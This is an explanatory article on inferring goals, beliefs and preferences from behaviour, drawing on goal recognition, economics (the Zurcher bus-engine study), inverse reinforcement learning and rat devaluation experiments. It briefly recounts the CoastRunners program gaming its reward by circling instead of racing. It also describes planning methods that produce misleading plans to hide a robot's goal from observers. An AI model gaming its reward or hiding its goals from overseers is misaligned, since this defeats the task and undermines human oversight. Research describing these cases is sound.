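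An observer who records the timing of moves, and not just their order, can apply Bayes' rule to pauses as well as steps. Suppose people pause for more than five seconds before 60% of moves towards a difficult goal and 20% of moves towards an easy one. If both goals are equally likely at first, a pause that long raises the probability of the difficult goal to 75%, and a shorter one lowers it to 33%.

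Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky tested whether people use it. They recruited 100 participants and kept the data from 95. The task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a maze. Participants first tried to solve puzzles themselves, some of which had no solution. They then watched another player's opening moves, including how long the player thought, and rated which of two positions the player was pushing the box towards.

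| What participants saw | Average confidence in one of the two goals |
|---|---|
| Only one goal is possible: no moves yet | 0.56 in the possible goal |
| A move towards the possible goal | 0.81 |
| A move towards the impossible goal | 0.24 |
| One goal is easy: no moves yet | 0.69 in the easy goal |
| An ambiguous move after a short pause | 0.86 |
| The same move after a long pause | 0.75 |
| One goal has two good routes and the other has one: no moves yet | 0.50 in the goal with one route |
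| An ambiguous move after a short pause | 0.58 |
| The same move after a long pause | 0.56 |

Participants relied far more on the player's moves than on pauses. When they did use pauses, they took a long one as a sign that the player was working out something difficult. They made almost no use of pauses as a sign that the player was choosing between two routes, which was reasonable because pauses give little information about this. When the participants played the game themselves, they took 2.8 seconds before the key move for easy goals and 7.8 for hard ones, but 5.9 seconds when there was one good route and 6.8 when there were two.

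Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky also compared several models' predictions with the participants' ratings. The model that fit best overall did not use pauses, though including them improved the predictions for puzzles with an easy goal. Models in which the player plans a few moves at a time did much better than Ramírez and Geffner's method, in which the player has a complete plan from the start.

The results for impossible goals are also more consistent with a player who plans as they go. Before any moves, 61% of responses favoured the possible goal, but this seems to be mostly a preference for easy goals, with impossible goals at the hard extreme. After seeing a move towards the impossible goal, participants inferred that the player was pursuing it. This matched their own experience, as they took about 15 steps on average before realising that a puzzle had no solution. An observer who rules out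 impossible goals would misinterpret the steps people take before they realise this.

### Tests of language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained on many descriptions of what people do and why, so they might recognise goals without a planner. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four models on standard problems without giving them worked examples. The problems involved stacking blocks, activities on a campus, delivering packages and moving containers with robots. Each model received a formal description of the available actions, the starting situation, a list of possible goals (14.5 on average) and some of the actor's actions.

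Gusmão and colleagues compared the models with a program that uses landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. For instance, boiling water is a landmark for making tea. The program chooses the goal for which the largest share of landmarks has been observed. In the table, an answer is correct if the true goal is among those that the model or program rates most likely.

| Share of actions observed | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
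|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

GPT-OSS's lead with few observations comes partly from naming more goals. When shown 10% of the actions, it named an average of 4.9 goals as most likely, compared with 1.3 for the landmark program, so it had more chances to include the right one. Its precision, the share of goals in each answer that were correct, averaged only 28%, against 39% for the landmark program. When shown every action, GPT-OSS usually named a single goal, and its precision was 94%, compared with 89% for the landmark program.

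GPT-4o recognised goals no better when given all the actions than when given a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of which goals are likely and failed to combine the observations. Its written explanations often contradicted its scores. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time of the tests, improved with more evidence but sometimes lost track of the blocks even when given every move.

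Some of the differences may come from how the test was set up. GPT-OSS generated six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, which may be why it did better. The prompt also did not mention that actions could be missing. Some models detected that the listed actions could not follow one another directly, and Qwen sometimes refused to answer for this reason. On many other problems Qwen returned nothing, so its low scores partly reflect failures to produce an answer in the required form.

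### Several plans for the same goal

Most test problems contain plans from a small family of planning programs. A recogniser may learn patterns specific to those programs' plans, or its designers may unintentionally favour them. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues therefore produced five different plans for each goal and tested the landmark program on all of them (*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, 2026). In one example with half of the actions missing, the program recognised the goal from only one of the five plans.

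They then measured precision, the share of selected goals that were correct, while requiring the program to succeed on a minimum share of the five plans. When the program was given a tenth of the actions, precision was 81% with no minimum and 13% if it had to succeed on all five plans. These figures rose to 91% and 54% with half the actions, and to 95% and 93% with all of them.

Much of this fall would happen without any bias, because five successes are harder than one. A program with an independent 70% chance of recognising each plan would recognise all five only 17% of the time. Abdelwahed and colleagues also compare the program's accuracy, which gives credit for rejecting wrong goals, with its results on the older data. Given a tenth of the actions, the program scored 85% on the older data and between 95% and 76% on the new data, depending on the minimum. The comparison therefore leaves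 it unclear whether the older problems were easier, but it does show that a program can recognise a goal from one plan and miss it in another when many steps are missing.

### Tasks within tasks

People usually think of cooking as a few large tasks, such as making soup, rather than dozens of separate movements. Planners can represent this with a hierarchical task network, which breaks each task into smaller ones until only single actions remain. Daniel Höller and colleagues published an earlier recogniser for such networks in 2018, but it could only accept or reject a goal. Suppose the network for soup does not include a plate. If a cook picks up an onion, chops it and then picks up a plate, the recogniser rejects soup as the goal.

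*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities instead. Its model assumes that the actor first chooses how to break the task down, usually preferring ways that take less effort, and then chooses an order for the actions. The observer sees some of these actions without knowing how much of the plan is complete. The model recognised goals better than Höller's method on two sets of standard problems.

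The framework also allows for stray actions, which are unrelated to the goal. In a simplified version, suppose each stray action multiplies a goal's probability by 0.05. If the goal is making soup, only picking up the plate is stray, so the factor is 0.05. If the goal is setting the table, the two onion actions are stray, so the factor is 0.05², or 0.0025. If the two goals are otherwise equally likely, the probability of soup is about 95%.

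The model favours shorter plans when the actor's progress is unknown. Suppose the actor has taken only two actions, and the observer has seen them both and found that they fit either a four-step plan or an eight-step plan. If the actor is equally likely to be at any stage of a plan, including the start, the probability of having completed exactly two steps is one in five for the four-step plan and one in nine for the eight-step plan. With equal priors, the four-step plan therefore has a 64% probability.

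### A fixed list of goals and assumed beliefs

All these methods choose from a list of possible goals that someone wrote in advance. In the grid example, if the woman is going to a bus stop at (6,0) but the list contains only the café and the library, the observer is still 98% sure of the café. If the list also includes the bus stop, the observer gives the bus stop and the café 49% each. Likewise, an observer can explain why Californians stocked up on cigarettes only if "avoid the tax" is on the list.

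A planner can construct routes that are missing from a plan library, but it cannot add a goal that is missing. Observers with limited time may not consider every route. Rosa and colleagues model an observer who knows only a sample of the possible action sequences and treats anything outside the sample as not directed at the goal. They apply this model to planning by having a planner first explore the partial plans that look most directed at its own goal. This improved some of the best existing planners.

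An observer using these methods also needs to know what the actor believes. Suppose the woman has heard that the streets going north from (0,0) and (1,0) are closed. As she sees it, every route to the library or the café starts with two blocks east, so her steps don't show which one she is heading for, and each goal stays at 50%. An observer who has not heard the news will calculate as if the streets were open and get 98% for the café, which is a mistake even if the news is false.

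*Goal Recognition over POMDPs* extends Ramírez and Geffner's approach to actors who have incomplete information and learn as they act. An actor looking for a cup may open several cupboards that turn out to contain plates, even though she wants nothing from them. But the observer shares the actor's model of the world and has to infer only her goal. If the observer doesn't know her beliefs either, even a long record of her steps may not reveal her goal.

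Plans based on false beliefs cause a similar problem. A man who wrongly thinks that the library is at (4,0), where the café is, will walk to the café, and each step will make the observer more confident that the café is his goal. The rationality parameter does not help, because it allows for occasional inefficient steps, and his route is the most efficient one given his belief. The observer may have no evidence of his real goal until he arrives and is surprised.

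### Actors who advertise or hide their goals

In the examples so far, people act as they would if nobody were watching. Kautz calls recognising plans in this situation "keyhole" recognition and contrasts it with "intended" recognition, in which the actor deliberately makes the goal clear. In a third case, the actor tries to mislead the observer.

A walker on the grid can sometimes reveal or disguise her goal without walking any farther. Suppose she is going to the park at (4,4), and the observer thinks she may be going to the café instead. Her shortest route is eight blocks whether she starts north or east. The formula gives the park a probability of 99.5% if she starts with three blocks north, but only 36% if she starts with three blocks east, in which case the observer will probably expect her to stop at the café.

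Researchers in robotics call a plan legible if it makes the goal easy to recognise. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes experiments by Anca Dragan and colleagues in which robot arms curved away from other objects they might have been reaching for. The curved path was longer than necessary, but people who worked with the robots found their movements easier to interpret, and the collaboration went more smoothly.

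Persiani and Hellström's own method uses a planner to choose the sequence of actions that should let an observer recognise a robot's true goal soonest. The robot needs a model of how the observer interprets its actions, which may differ from its own model of the task. If a person does not know that the robot must fetch a tool before it can open a panel, they will not infer anything about the panel from seeing it fetch the tool. On standard planning problems, more legible plans were generally less efficient, so Persiani and Hellström had to add a term that balances legibility against efficiency. Some problems also left little room to make the goal clearer.

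The same calculation can help an actor hide a goal by choosing steps that suggest a different one. Persiani and Hellström describe work by Anagha Kulkarni and colleagues in which one planning method produces either legible or misleading plans. A later version handles friendly and hostile observers at the same time, so a robot can show its goal to its team without revealing it to an opponent.

A person may take a detour to mislead the observer. A woman who wants to hide that she is going to the library can start by walking two blocks east, as in the first grid example. This adds four blocks to her walk and leaves the observer 98% sure that she is going to the café. The formula gives the wrong answer because it treats every step that lengthens the walk as an error by the actor. If the observer knows that three in ten people going to the library start this way to hide their goal, the probability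 of the café falls to 75%. The observer cannot learn how common such detours are from the two steps alone.

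## What a bus manager wanted: separating goals from beliefs and foresight

The observer in the grid examples knew the penalty for each step and had to work out where the walker was going. Economists, by contrast, often know roughly what someone is trying to do, but not how much each outcome matters to that person or how far ahead they look.

The standard example is Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided when each bus needed a new engine. Rust (1987) used Zurcher's records in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* to estimate the costs he had in mind and to test whether he looked ahead. Zurcher replaced engines partly to prevent breakdowns, and the records don't show the breakdowns he prevented.

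### Keeping or replacing an engine

Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings and a repair diary for 162 buses, covering December 1974 to May 1985. The engines Zurcher replaced had lasted five years and more than 200,000 miles on average, but the mileage ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000. Rust estimated his model on the 104 newest buses, which gave him 8,156 monthly records and 60 replacements.

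Replacing an engine cost about $9,500 on buses built in 1979 or later and $7,500 on buses built in 1975, yet Zurcher replaced the more expensive engines 57,600 miles sooner on average.

In the model, Zurcher decides every month whether to keep each engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Let x be the miles a bus has run on its current engine. The value of the bus to him, if he makes the best decisions from now on, is

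V(x, ε) = max{ K(x) + ε₀, N + ε₁ }

K(x) = −c(x) + βE[V(x′, ε′) | x]

N = −R − c(0) + βE[V(x′, ε′) | 0]

K(x) is the value of keeping the engine, and N is the value of installing a new one. The running cost c(x) covers a month's maintenance, fuel and insurance, plus Zurcher's estimate of the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down. R is the cost of replacing the engine, and β is the monthly discount factor. The last term in each line is the average value of the bus next month, when it will have x′ miles on its engine. After a replacement, the mileage restarts from zero, so N has 0 where K(x) has x.

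The terms ε₀ and ε₁ stand for circumstances that Zurcher knows and the observer does not. A driver's report that the bus is running smoothly raises ε₀, and a full workshop lowers ε₁. Without these terms, the model would predict that Zurcher replaces every engine at the same mileage, which he did not do.

An equation like this, which defines the value of a situation now using its value next month, is called a Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Rust assumed that ε varies independently from month to month and follows a distribution that gives a simple formula for Zurcher's choices:

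P(replace | x) = 1/(1 + exp[K(x) − N])

To estimate the costs, a computer program tries a value for R and a formula for c(x), solves the Bellman equation, and calculates how probable Zurcher's actual decisions would be with those costs. It repeats this until it finds the costs that make his decisions most probable. Costs can be estimated from decisions only relative to the size of ε, so Rust used the actual price of an engine to convert the estimates into dollars.

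### A manager who looks ahead and one who does not

Rust compared two models of Zurcher's decisions. In the first, β is 0.9999, which means Zurcher cares almost as much about next month as about this one. In the second, β is zero, which means he cares only about this month. Both models assume that running costs rise in a straight line with mileage.

| | Buses built in 1979 or later | Buses built in 1975 |
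|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing an engine | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Rise in monthly running costs per 5,000 miles, if Zurcher looks ahead | $3.75 | $1.70 |
| The same rise, if he ignores the future | $126 | $70 |
| Significance level of the test against a Zurcher who ignores the future | 2.9% | 5.3% |

If Zurcher looks ahead, the estimates explain the odd pattern. He replaced engines sooner on the newer buses because he thought their running costs rose more than twice as fast.

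If we assume Zurcher ignores the future, the estimated costs are hard to believe. Such a manager would replace an engine only when the saving in a single month was close to the whole cost of the replacement. For the newer buses, running costs after 300,000 miles would have to be about $7,500 a month higher than with a new engine, compared with an estimate of $225 if he looks ahead.

The statistical evidence against the second Zurcher is modest for each group of buses. It is much stronger when the groups are combined, with a significance level of about 0.04%, but the data also reject the assumption that both groups have the same costs. Ferrall (2023) repeated the analysis in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* and found that the original program had slightly misplaced the mileage of buses just after a replacement. Correcting this barely changed the significance levels.

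Rust also tested the assumption that ε does not persist from month to month. He could not reject it for the 1975 buses, but he rejected it at the 0.4% level for the newer buses, so the estimates for the newer buses are less reliable.

### Why the choices do not settle it

The result of testing whether Zurcher ignored the future depends on the shape assumed for the cost curve. Rust tried several shapes and measured each version's fit by its log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual decisions. The table shows how much higher the log likelihood is with a β of 0.9999 than with a Zurcher who ignores the future. A difference of at least 1.92 is significant at the 5% level.

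| Shape of the cost curve | Buses built in 1979 or later | Buses built in 1975 | All 104 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.36 | 1.87 | 6.39 |
| Quadratic | 0.21 | 0.37 | 1.39 |
| Cubic | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Any shape | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a quadratic curve, no group of buses gives a significant result. With a curve of any shape, the two versions fit equally well.

A two-month example shows why. Suppose a company will sell a bus in two months, at a price that does not depend on the engine's condition. The engine is worn, and the manager can replace it at the start of either month. Depending on how busy the workshop is, the replacement costs between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely. The manager knows this cost before deciding, but the observer does not.

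Suppose also that a worn engine adds $200 to running costs each month. In the second month, the manager replaces a worn engine if the replacement costs less than $200, which happens 20% of the time. Starting that month with a worn engine therefore costs $180 on average, because the manager pays an average of about $100 for a replacement in 20% of cases and $200 in extra running costs in the rest. In the first month, a manager with a discount factor of one replaces a worn engine if the replacement costs less than $380, which is the $200 in extra running costs that month plus the $180 expected in the second.

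A manager who ignores the future would behave the same way if a worn engine added $380 to running costs in the first month.

| Discount factor | Extra running cost, month 1 | Extra running cost, month 2 | Chance of replacement, month 1 | Chance of replacement, month 2, if still worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $200 | 38% | 20% |
| 0.5 | $290 | $200 | 38% | 20% |
| 0 | $380 | $200 | 38% | 20% |

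All three managers would produce the same records, no matter how many buses were observed, but they would respond differently to news. If the company decided to sell the bus after one month instead of two, the far-sighted manager would replace the engine only 20% of the time, while the short-sighted one would still replace it 38% of the time.

A quantity is identified if no two values of it would produce the same data. Rust showed in 1994 that models of this kind are generally not identified. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much the data leave undetermined. They assume that people know the true probabilities of what follows each choice, that unrecorded circumstances add to the payoffs and do not persist, and that the number of recorded situations is finite. The observer can then pick any discount factor, any distribution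 for the unrecorded circumstances, and any present and future payoffs for one option, such as keeping the engine. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other options will reproduce the data.

Any replacement record that fits a far-sighted manager therefore also fits one who ignores the future. Rust recognised this in a footnote, and argued that β must be large because a β of zero implies implausible running costs. This argument relies on knowledge from outside the replacement record. Rust did not have the company's maintenance accounts, which would have provided a stronger check because the two estimates of the extra monthly cost at 300,000 miles differ by a factor of more than thirty.

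In the straight-line version with foresight, the monthly chance of replacement levels off at about 7% at high mileages, whereas without foresight it passes 20% by 450,000 miles. Few buses ran that far, so the records provide little evidence about which is right. Rust showed Zurcher several such curves, and Zurcher chose the ones that level off. His choice counts against the straight-line version without foresight, but he could have ignored the future and still produced the same curve if his running costs levelled off too.

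### Restrictions that identify the discount factor

To find the discount factor, the observer needs something that changes the future consequences of a choice without changing its immediate payoff. Suppose two buses have the same mileage and cost the same to run this month, but one will move to a much longer route next month. A manager who ignores the future treats them alike. If the manager replaces the engine sooner on the bus that is about to move, the difference in timing shows how much weight the manager gives the future. This inference assumes that the new route does not affect present costs, an assumption economists call an exclusion restriction.

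In the two-month example, knowing that a worn engine costs the same in both months is enough to find the discount factor. The manager's choices in the second month show that this cost is $200. The cut-off of $380 in the first month then gives a discount factor of (380 − 200)/180, or one.

Magnac and Thesmar proved that one restriction can be enough to identify β. The restriction is that the difference in value between two plans is the same in two situations that lead to different futures. For example, one plan could be to replace the engine now and keep it next month, and the other to keep it in both months, with the best decisions after that in either case. Under this restriction, β is the solution of a linear equation. But the difference in value depends on everything that happens later, so it is hard to know when the restriction holds.

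A restriction on immediate payoffs is easier to defend. For example, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues studied a US drug insurance plan in which patients pay a larger share of the price once their spending for the year passes a threshold. A patient just below the threshold pays the same for today's prescription as one far below it, but is closer to paying more. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) showed that such restrictions narrow β to separate values but sometimes leave more than one. This is because a choice can have consequences in several later periods, so the equation can contain β², β³ and so on. If a choice brings a gain of one next month and a loss of one the month after, and behaviour shows that together they are worth 0.24 now, then β − β² = 0.24, and β could be 0.4 or 0.6.

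*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) uses changes in behaviour over time. A firm whose contract is about to end has less reason to repair a machine than a firm with years left, even if the machine and the repair cost are the same. In the paper's example, the observer knows how repairs affect a machine's condition and sees how often firms make them on three dates.

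| Date | Chance of repair, machine in good condition | Chance of repair, machine worn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 33.6% | 67.3% |

The calculation uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance of a repair divided by the chance of no repair. Because immediate payoffs are the same on every date, the log odds can change only if the future value of the machine's condition changes. With data from only two dates, any discount factor β fits, since a larger change in future value can offset a lower β. The choices on the third date show how that value changes from one date to the next. For machines in good condition, they imply that the log odds should rise by 0.132β between the first two dates. The actual rise is 0.106, so β is 0.80.

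This method doesn't require knowing what happens after the last recorded date. It assumes that payoffs and the effects of repairs stay constant, that firms know those effects, and that the unrecorded circumstances follow the same distribution as in Rust's model. It also needs behaviour to change over time. In Rust's model, Zurcher follows the same decision rule every month, and Liu and Lin show that every discount factor fits in that case.

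The method can also need a lot of data. In one of Liu and Lin's more informative simulations, with a true β of 0.8, the typical error was still about 0.055 after a million histories of seven decisions each, whereas Zurcher's records cover 104 buses.

All of these methods assume that people value the future as a discounted sum of separate monthly payoffs. In *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024) used a more general model in which people can also care about when uncertainty is resolved. A manager might prefer to learn early whether an engine will fail. This model fitted the bus data better, and they rejected the usual assumption for Zurcher. They warn that wrongly assuming separate payoffs leads to wrong conclusions about other tastes, such as how much a person minds risk.

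### Beliefs and wants in the same choice

The running cost in Rust's model already combines a belief with a want, because part of it is the chance of a breakdown multiplied by its cost. Rust had no data on breakdowns, so he could estimate only the total running cost. If Zurcher thought a bus had a 1% chance of breaking down and that a breakdown was as bad as losing $2,000, he would make the same choices as if he thought the chance was 2% and the loss $1,000.

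The same is true of umbrellas. Suppose carrying an umbrella is as bad as losing $2. A person who would pay $10 to stay dry carries one whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. A person who would pay only $2.50 carries one if the chance is above 80%. An observer who sees the umbrella cannot tell a strong dislike of getting wet from a firm belief that it will rain.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives an example from experiments with the ultimatum game. One player offers to share a sum of money with another. If the other player accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, neither gets anything. Players often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people want to be fair. Manski calculated the best offer for two kinds of player with three kinds of belief. For a sum of $10, the offers are:

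| What the player believes about the chance of acceptance | Best offer if the player wants only money | Best offer if the player wants fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for half | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Zero for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% for half | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Zero for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% only for the whole sum | $5.00 | $6.67 |

Four of the six combinations lead to an even split, including two in which the player cares only about money.

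Economists usually deal with this problem by assuming rational expectations, so that they only have to infer what people want. Manski finds the assumption implausible in many cases. To predict how much a degree will add to their earnings, for example, students have to solve a problem that labour economists have studied for decades and still disagree about. A wrong assumption about beliefs can also lead economists to misjudge what people want. If students ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, an economist who assumes that they take it into account may conclude that they do not care about earnings.

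### Asking people what they expect

Manski's solution is to ask people for the percentage chance of an event and combine their answers with their choices. If a woman carrying an umbrella says the chance of rain is 20%, staying dry must be worth at least $10 to her. If she says 80%, it may be worth as little as $2.50.

Percentages give more information than words. In a small survey before the 2000 US presidential election, ten people said they would "probably" vote. When the interviewer asked for a percentage, their answers ranged from 40% to 100%.

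Several surveys have compared such answers with what happened later, or with official statistics.

| Event | Average stated chance | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Men losing their job within a year | 15% | 18% |
| Women losing their job within a year | 21% | 18% |
| Men having no health insurance a year later | 15% | 15% |
| Women having no health insurance a year later | 16% | 13% |
| Burglary within a year, men's answers | 16% | 5% |
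| Burglary within a year, women's answers | 17% | 3% |
| Americans aged 15 or 16 dying before the age of 20 | 20% | 0.4% |

The job loss figures are not fully comparable because the later survey asked whether people had been out of work and looking for a job at any time in the year. The teenagers' answers about death are very inaccurate, but researchers found that the same group had mostly sensible expectations about other events, such as finishing school.

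People's average prediction can be right even if individuals cannot tell who is at risk, so researchers also need to follow the same people over time. Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry followed Americans in their fifties and early sixties who had estimated their chance of living to 75. Those who died within two years had given an average of 45%, while the survivors had given 65%. In Hendren's study, workers' answers about job loss also helped predict who would lose their jobs.

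To infer what someone wanted, an observer needs to know the belief the person acted on, even if it was wrong. A stated probability can therefore be useful even if it is inaccurate, provided the person believed it. The teenagers, like Hendren's workers, may not have believed the probabilities they stated.

There is some evidence that survey answers reflect lasting beliefs. When a US survey asked people twice, six months apart, for the chance that an investment in shares would gain value, their first answers helped to predict their second ones. Answers varied widely between people, although most probably had access to the same public information. So it would be a mistake to assume that everyone shares one rational forecast. In a later review, Manski describes research that casts doubt on whether people have well-defined probabilities in mind and report them accurately.

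### Machines that infer what people want

Rust described his study as an inverse problem. Engineers normally start with known costs and work out the best time to replace a machine, whereas he started with the replacements and worked out the costs. Computer scientists call a similar approach inverse reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Designers often write this function by hand, and it can fail to capture what they want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, a program got a high score by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward function the person seems to follow. A machine could then learn what people want without anyone writing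 it down.

In 2000, in one of the first papers on the subject, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed person always acts optimally. Even under this assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, if the reward is zero for everything, all actions are equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Their method chooses the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

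Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward does not change which actions are best. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can resolve the rest by watching an optimal actor in enough different environments.

But people often act against their own goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study what an observer can infer without assuming that the person is rational. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help.

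Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour fits every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. So a machine trying to help the person cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one, whatever it does.

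Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applied to Zurcher, the competing explanations would be these:

| What Zurcher wants | How he plans |
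|---|---|
| Low costs | Sensibly, with a few mistakes |
| High costs | By choosing whatever a sensible planner with the opposite goal would choose |
| Nothing | By replacing engines at certain mileages for no reason |
| To do, in each situation, exactly what he does | By taking whatever action gives the highest reward at once |

The explanation in which Zurcher wants high costs is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses the goal and the planner. The last two explanations are probably even simpler, because a program that already describes his behaviour needs only a few more lines to state them.

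The simplicity argument is less rigorous than the first theorem. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their claim is false in some contrived languages. They call their results "semi-formal" and limit them to "reasonable" languages, a term with no precise definition.

They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", about what people want or how they plan, that cannot be learned from observed behaviour. People who agree that someone is acting irrationally must already share some of these assumptions. Asking Zurcher what he wants would help only if the observer assumes that he knows his own goals and answers honestly.

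### Allowing for known biases

Researchers often respond by considering only a few kinds of planner. Many programs assume that people's mistakes are random, as Ramírez and Geffner's formula does. This assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore allowed for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred each person's biases and preferences together. This method cannot find a bias that its designers left out, just as a recogniser with a fixed list of goals cannot find a goal missing from the list.

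Even knowing the bias may not be enough to infer a person's goals. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward t periods away has weight βᵗ. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, people can make a plan and later abandon it, as smokers do when they keep putting off quitting. Only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals.

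*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits afterwards, and zero for going home. With k equal to one, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3, or 1, so the person buys a membership. Once at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2, or −1, so the person goes home.

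Now compare this person with another, who likes being a member but gets nothing out of exercise.

| | Wants the benefits of exercise | Likes only being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying a membership | −1 | +1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward afterwards | +30 | 0 |
| Value of buying a membership, before the purchase | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once at the gym | −1 | −1 |
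| Best plan, before the purchase | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Suppose both people expect to follow their best plan, and choose an option more often the more they value it. At each decision, each option is worth the same to both of them, so they behave the same way and make mistakes equally often. An observer with unlimited data who knows exactly how they discount the future still cannot tell them apart. A machine built to help them would need to distinguish them, because only one would benefit from encouragement to exercise.

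Skalse and Abate show that this is a general problem. When people do not discount exponentially, their behaviour does not reveal enough about their rewards to determine which behaviour would be best for them. Most of their results assume that there are finitely many situations and actions and that every sequence of decisions ends. They also assume that the observer knows the person's full decision rule and how it follows from the rewards.

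Further assumptions about payoffs can reduce the ambiguity, as they did for Zurcher. Liu and Lin describe a 2026 method by the economist Tsubota that estimates long-run discounting separately from present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards. It weights later payoffs by αδ, αδ² and so on, where δ is the long-run discount factor and an α below one represents present bias. To identify α and δ, Tsubota assumes that certain payoffs are equal in different situations and uses changes in choices over time. In the gym example, an observer who knew that buying a membership had a reward of −1 for everyone could rule out the person who likes only being a member.

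It would also help to ask each person, when they buy the membership, for the percentage chance that they will exercise that week. At that point, the person who wants the benefits expects to exercise and the other does not.

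## Changing an outcome to see whether behaviour follows

An observer who can intervene does not have to rely on the order of events. Suppose a man drives to the same supermarket every Saturday, and the observer suspects that he goes for its cheap petrol. The observer could raise the petrol price, make sure the man hears about it, and see whether he still comes. If he goes elsewhere, the cheap petrol was at least part of his reason. If he still comes, he may want something else from the supermarket or may go out of habit.

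An act done for an outcome and a habit have different causes. A man who goes to a petrol station on Saturday because he wants petrol is acting on what he expects to find there. If he goes out of habit, he is acting because of what happened on earlier Saturdays, so an observer who looks for causes only among earlier events will be right about him.

### Making a food unpleasant

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type whether or not they pressed. To give each rat an aversion to one of the foods, they injected it with lithium chloride, which causes illness, after it ate that food. The experimental group was given an aversion to the earned food, and the control group to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food. Psychologists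 call this kind of experiment outcome devaluation. The table shows what two explanations of pressing predict for the final test.

| Food that became unpleasant | If rats press because they expect the food | If rats press out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Earned food (experimental group) | Less pressing | No change |
| Free food (control group) | No change | No change |

Adams and Dickinson found in two experiments that the experimental group pressed less than the control group, which fits the first explanation. The rats got the two foods on separate days in one experiment, and the foods alternated within each session in the other.

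The lever must deliver no food during the test. If it did, a rat could press, taste something unpleasant and learn to stop, which requires no foresight. In this test, no rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked. The rats in the experimental group could press less only by combining two things they had learned separately: that the lever produces this food, and that the food is now unpleasant. A habit links the sight of the lever to the act of pressing and contains no information about the food, so making the food unpleasant should not weaken it.

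The control group rules out the possibility that illness makes rats less active in general. Later tests confirmed that this group was about as averse to the free food as the experimental group was to the earned food.

Devaluing the food usually reduces pressing without stopping it. Butterfill (2022), in *Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science*, notes that this seems puzzling, because pressing out of habit should not decline and a rat that presses only for the food should stop. The usual explanation is that habit and the goal of getting food control the pressing at the same time.

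### When the rat finds out

In most of these experiments, a rat becomes ill several times after eating the food. In the early 1990s, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson made rats ill only once, after a session in which they had pressed a lever for sucrose. In the test, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again beforehand. These rats learned that the sucrose had lost its value when they tasted it again, so an observer who assumed they had learned this from the illness would wrongly conclude that they had been pressing out of habit.

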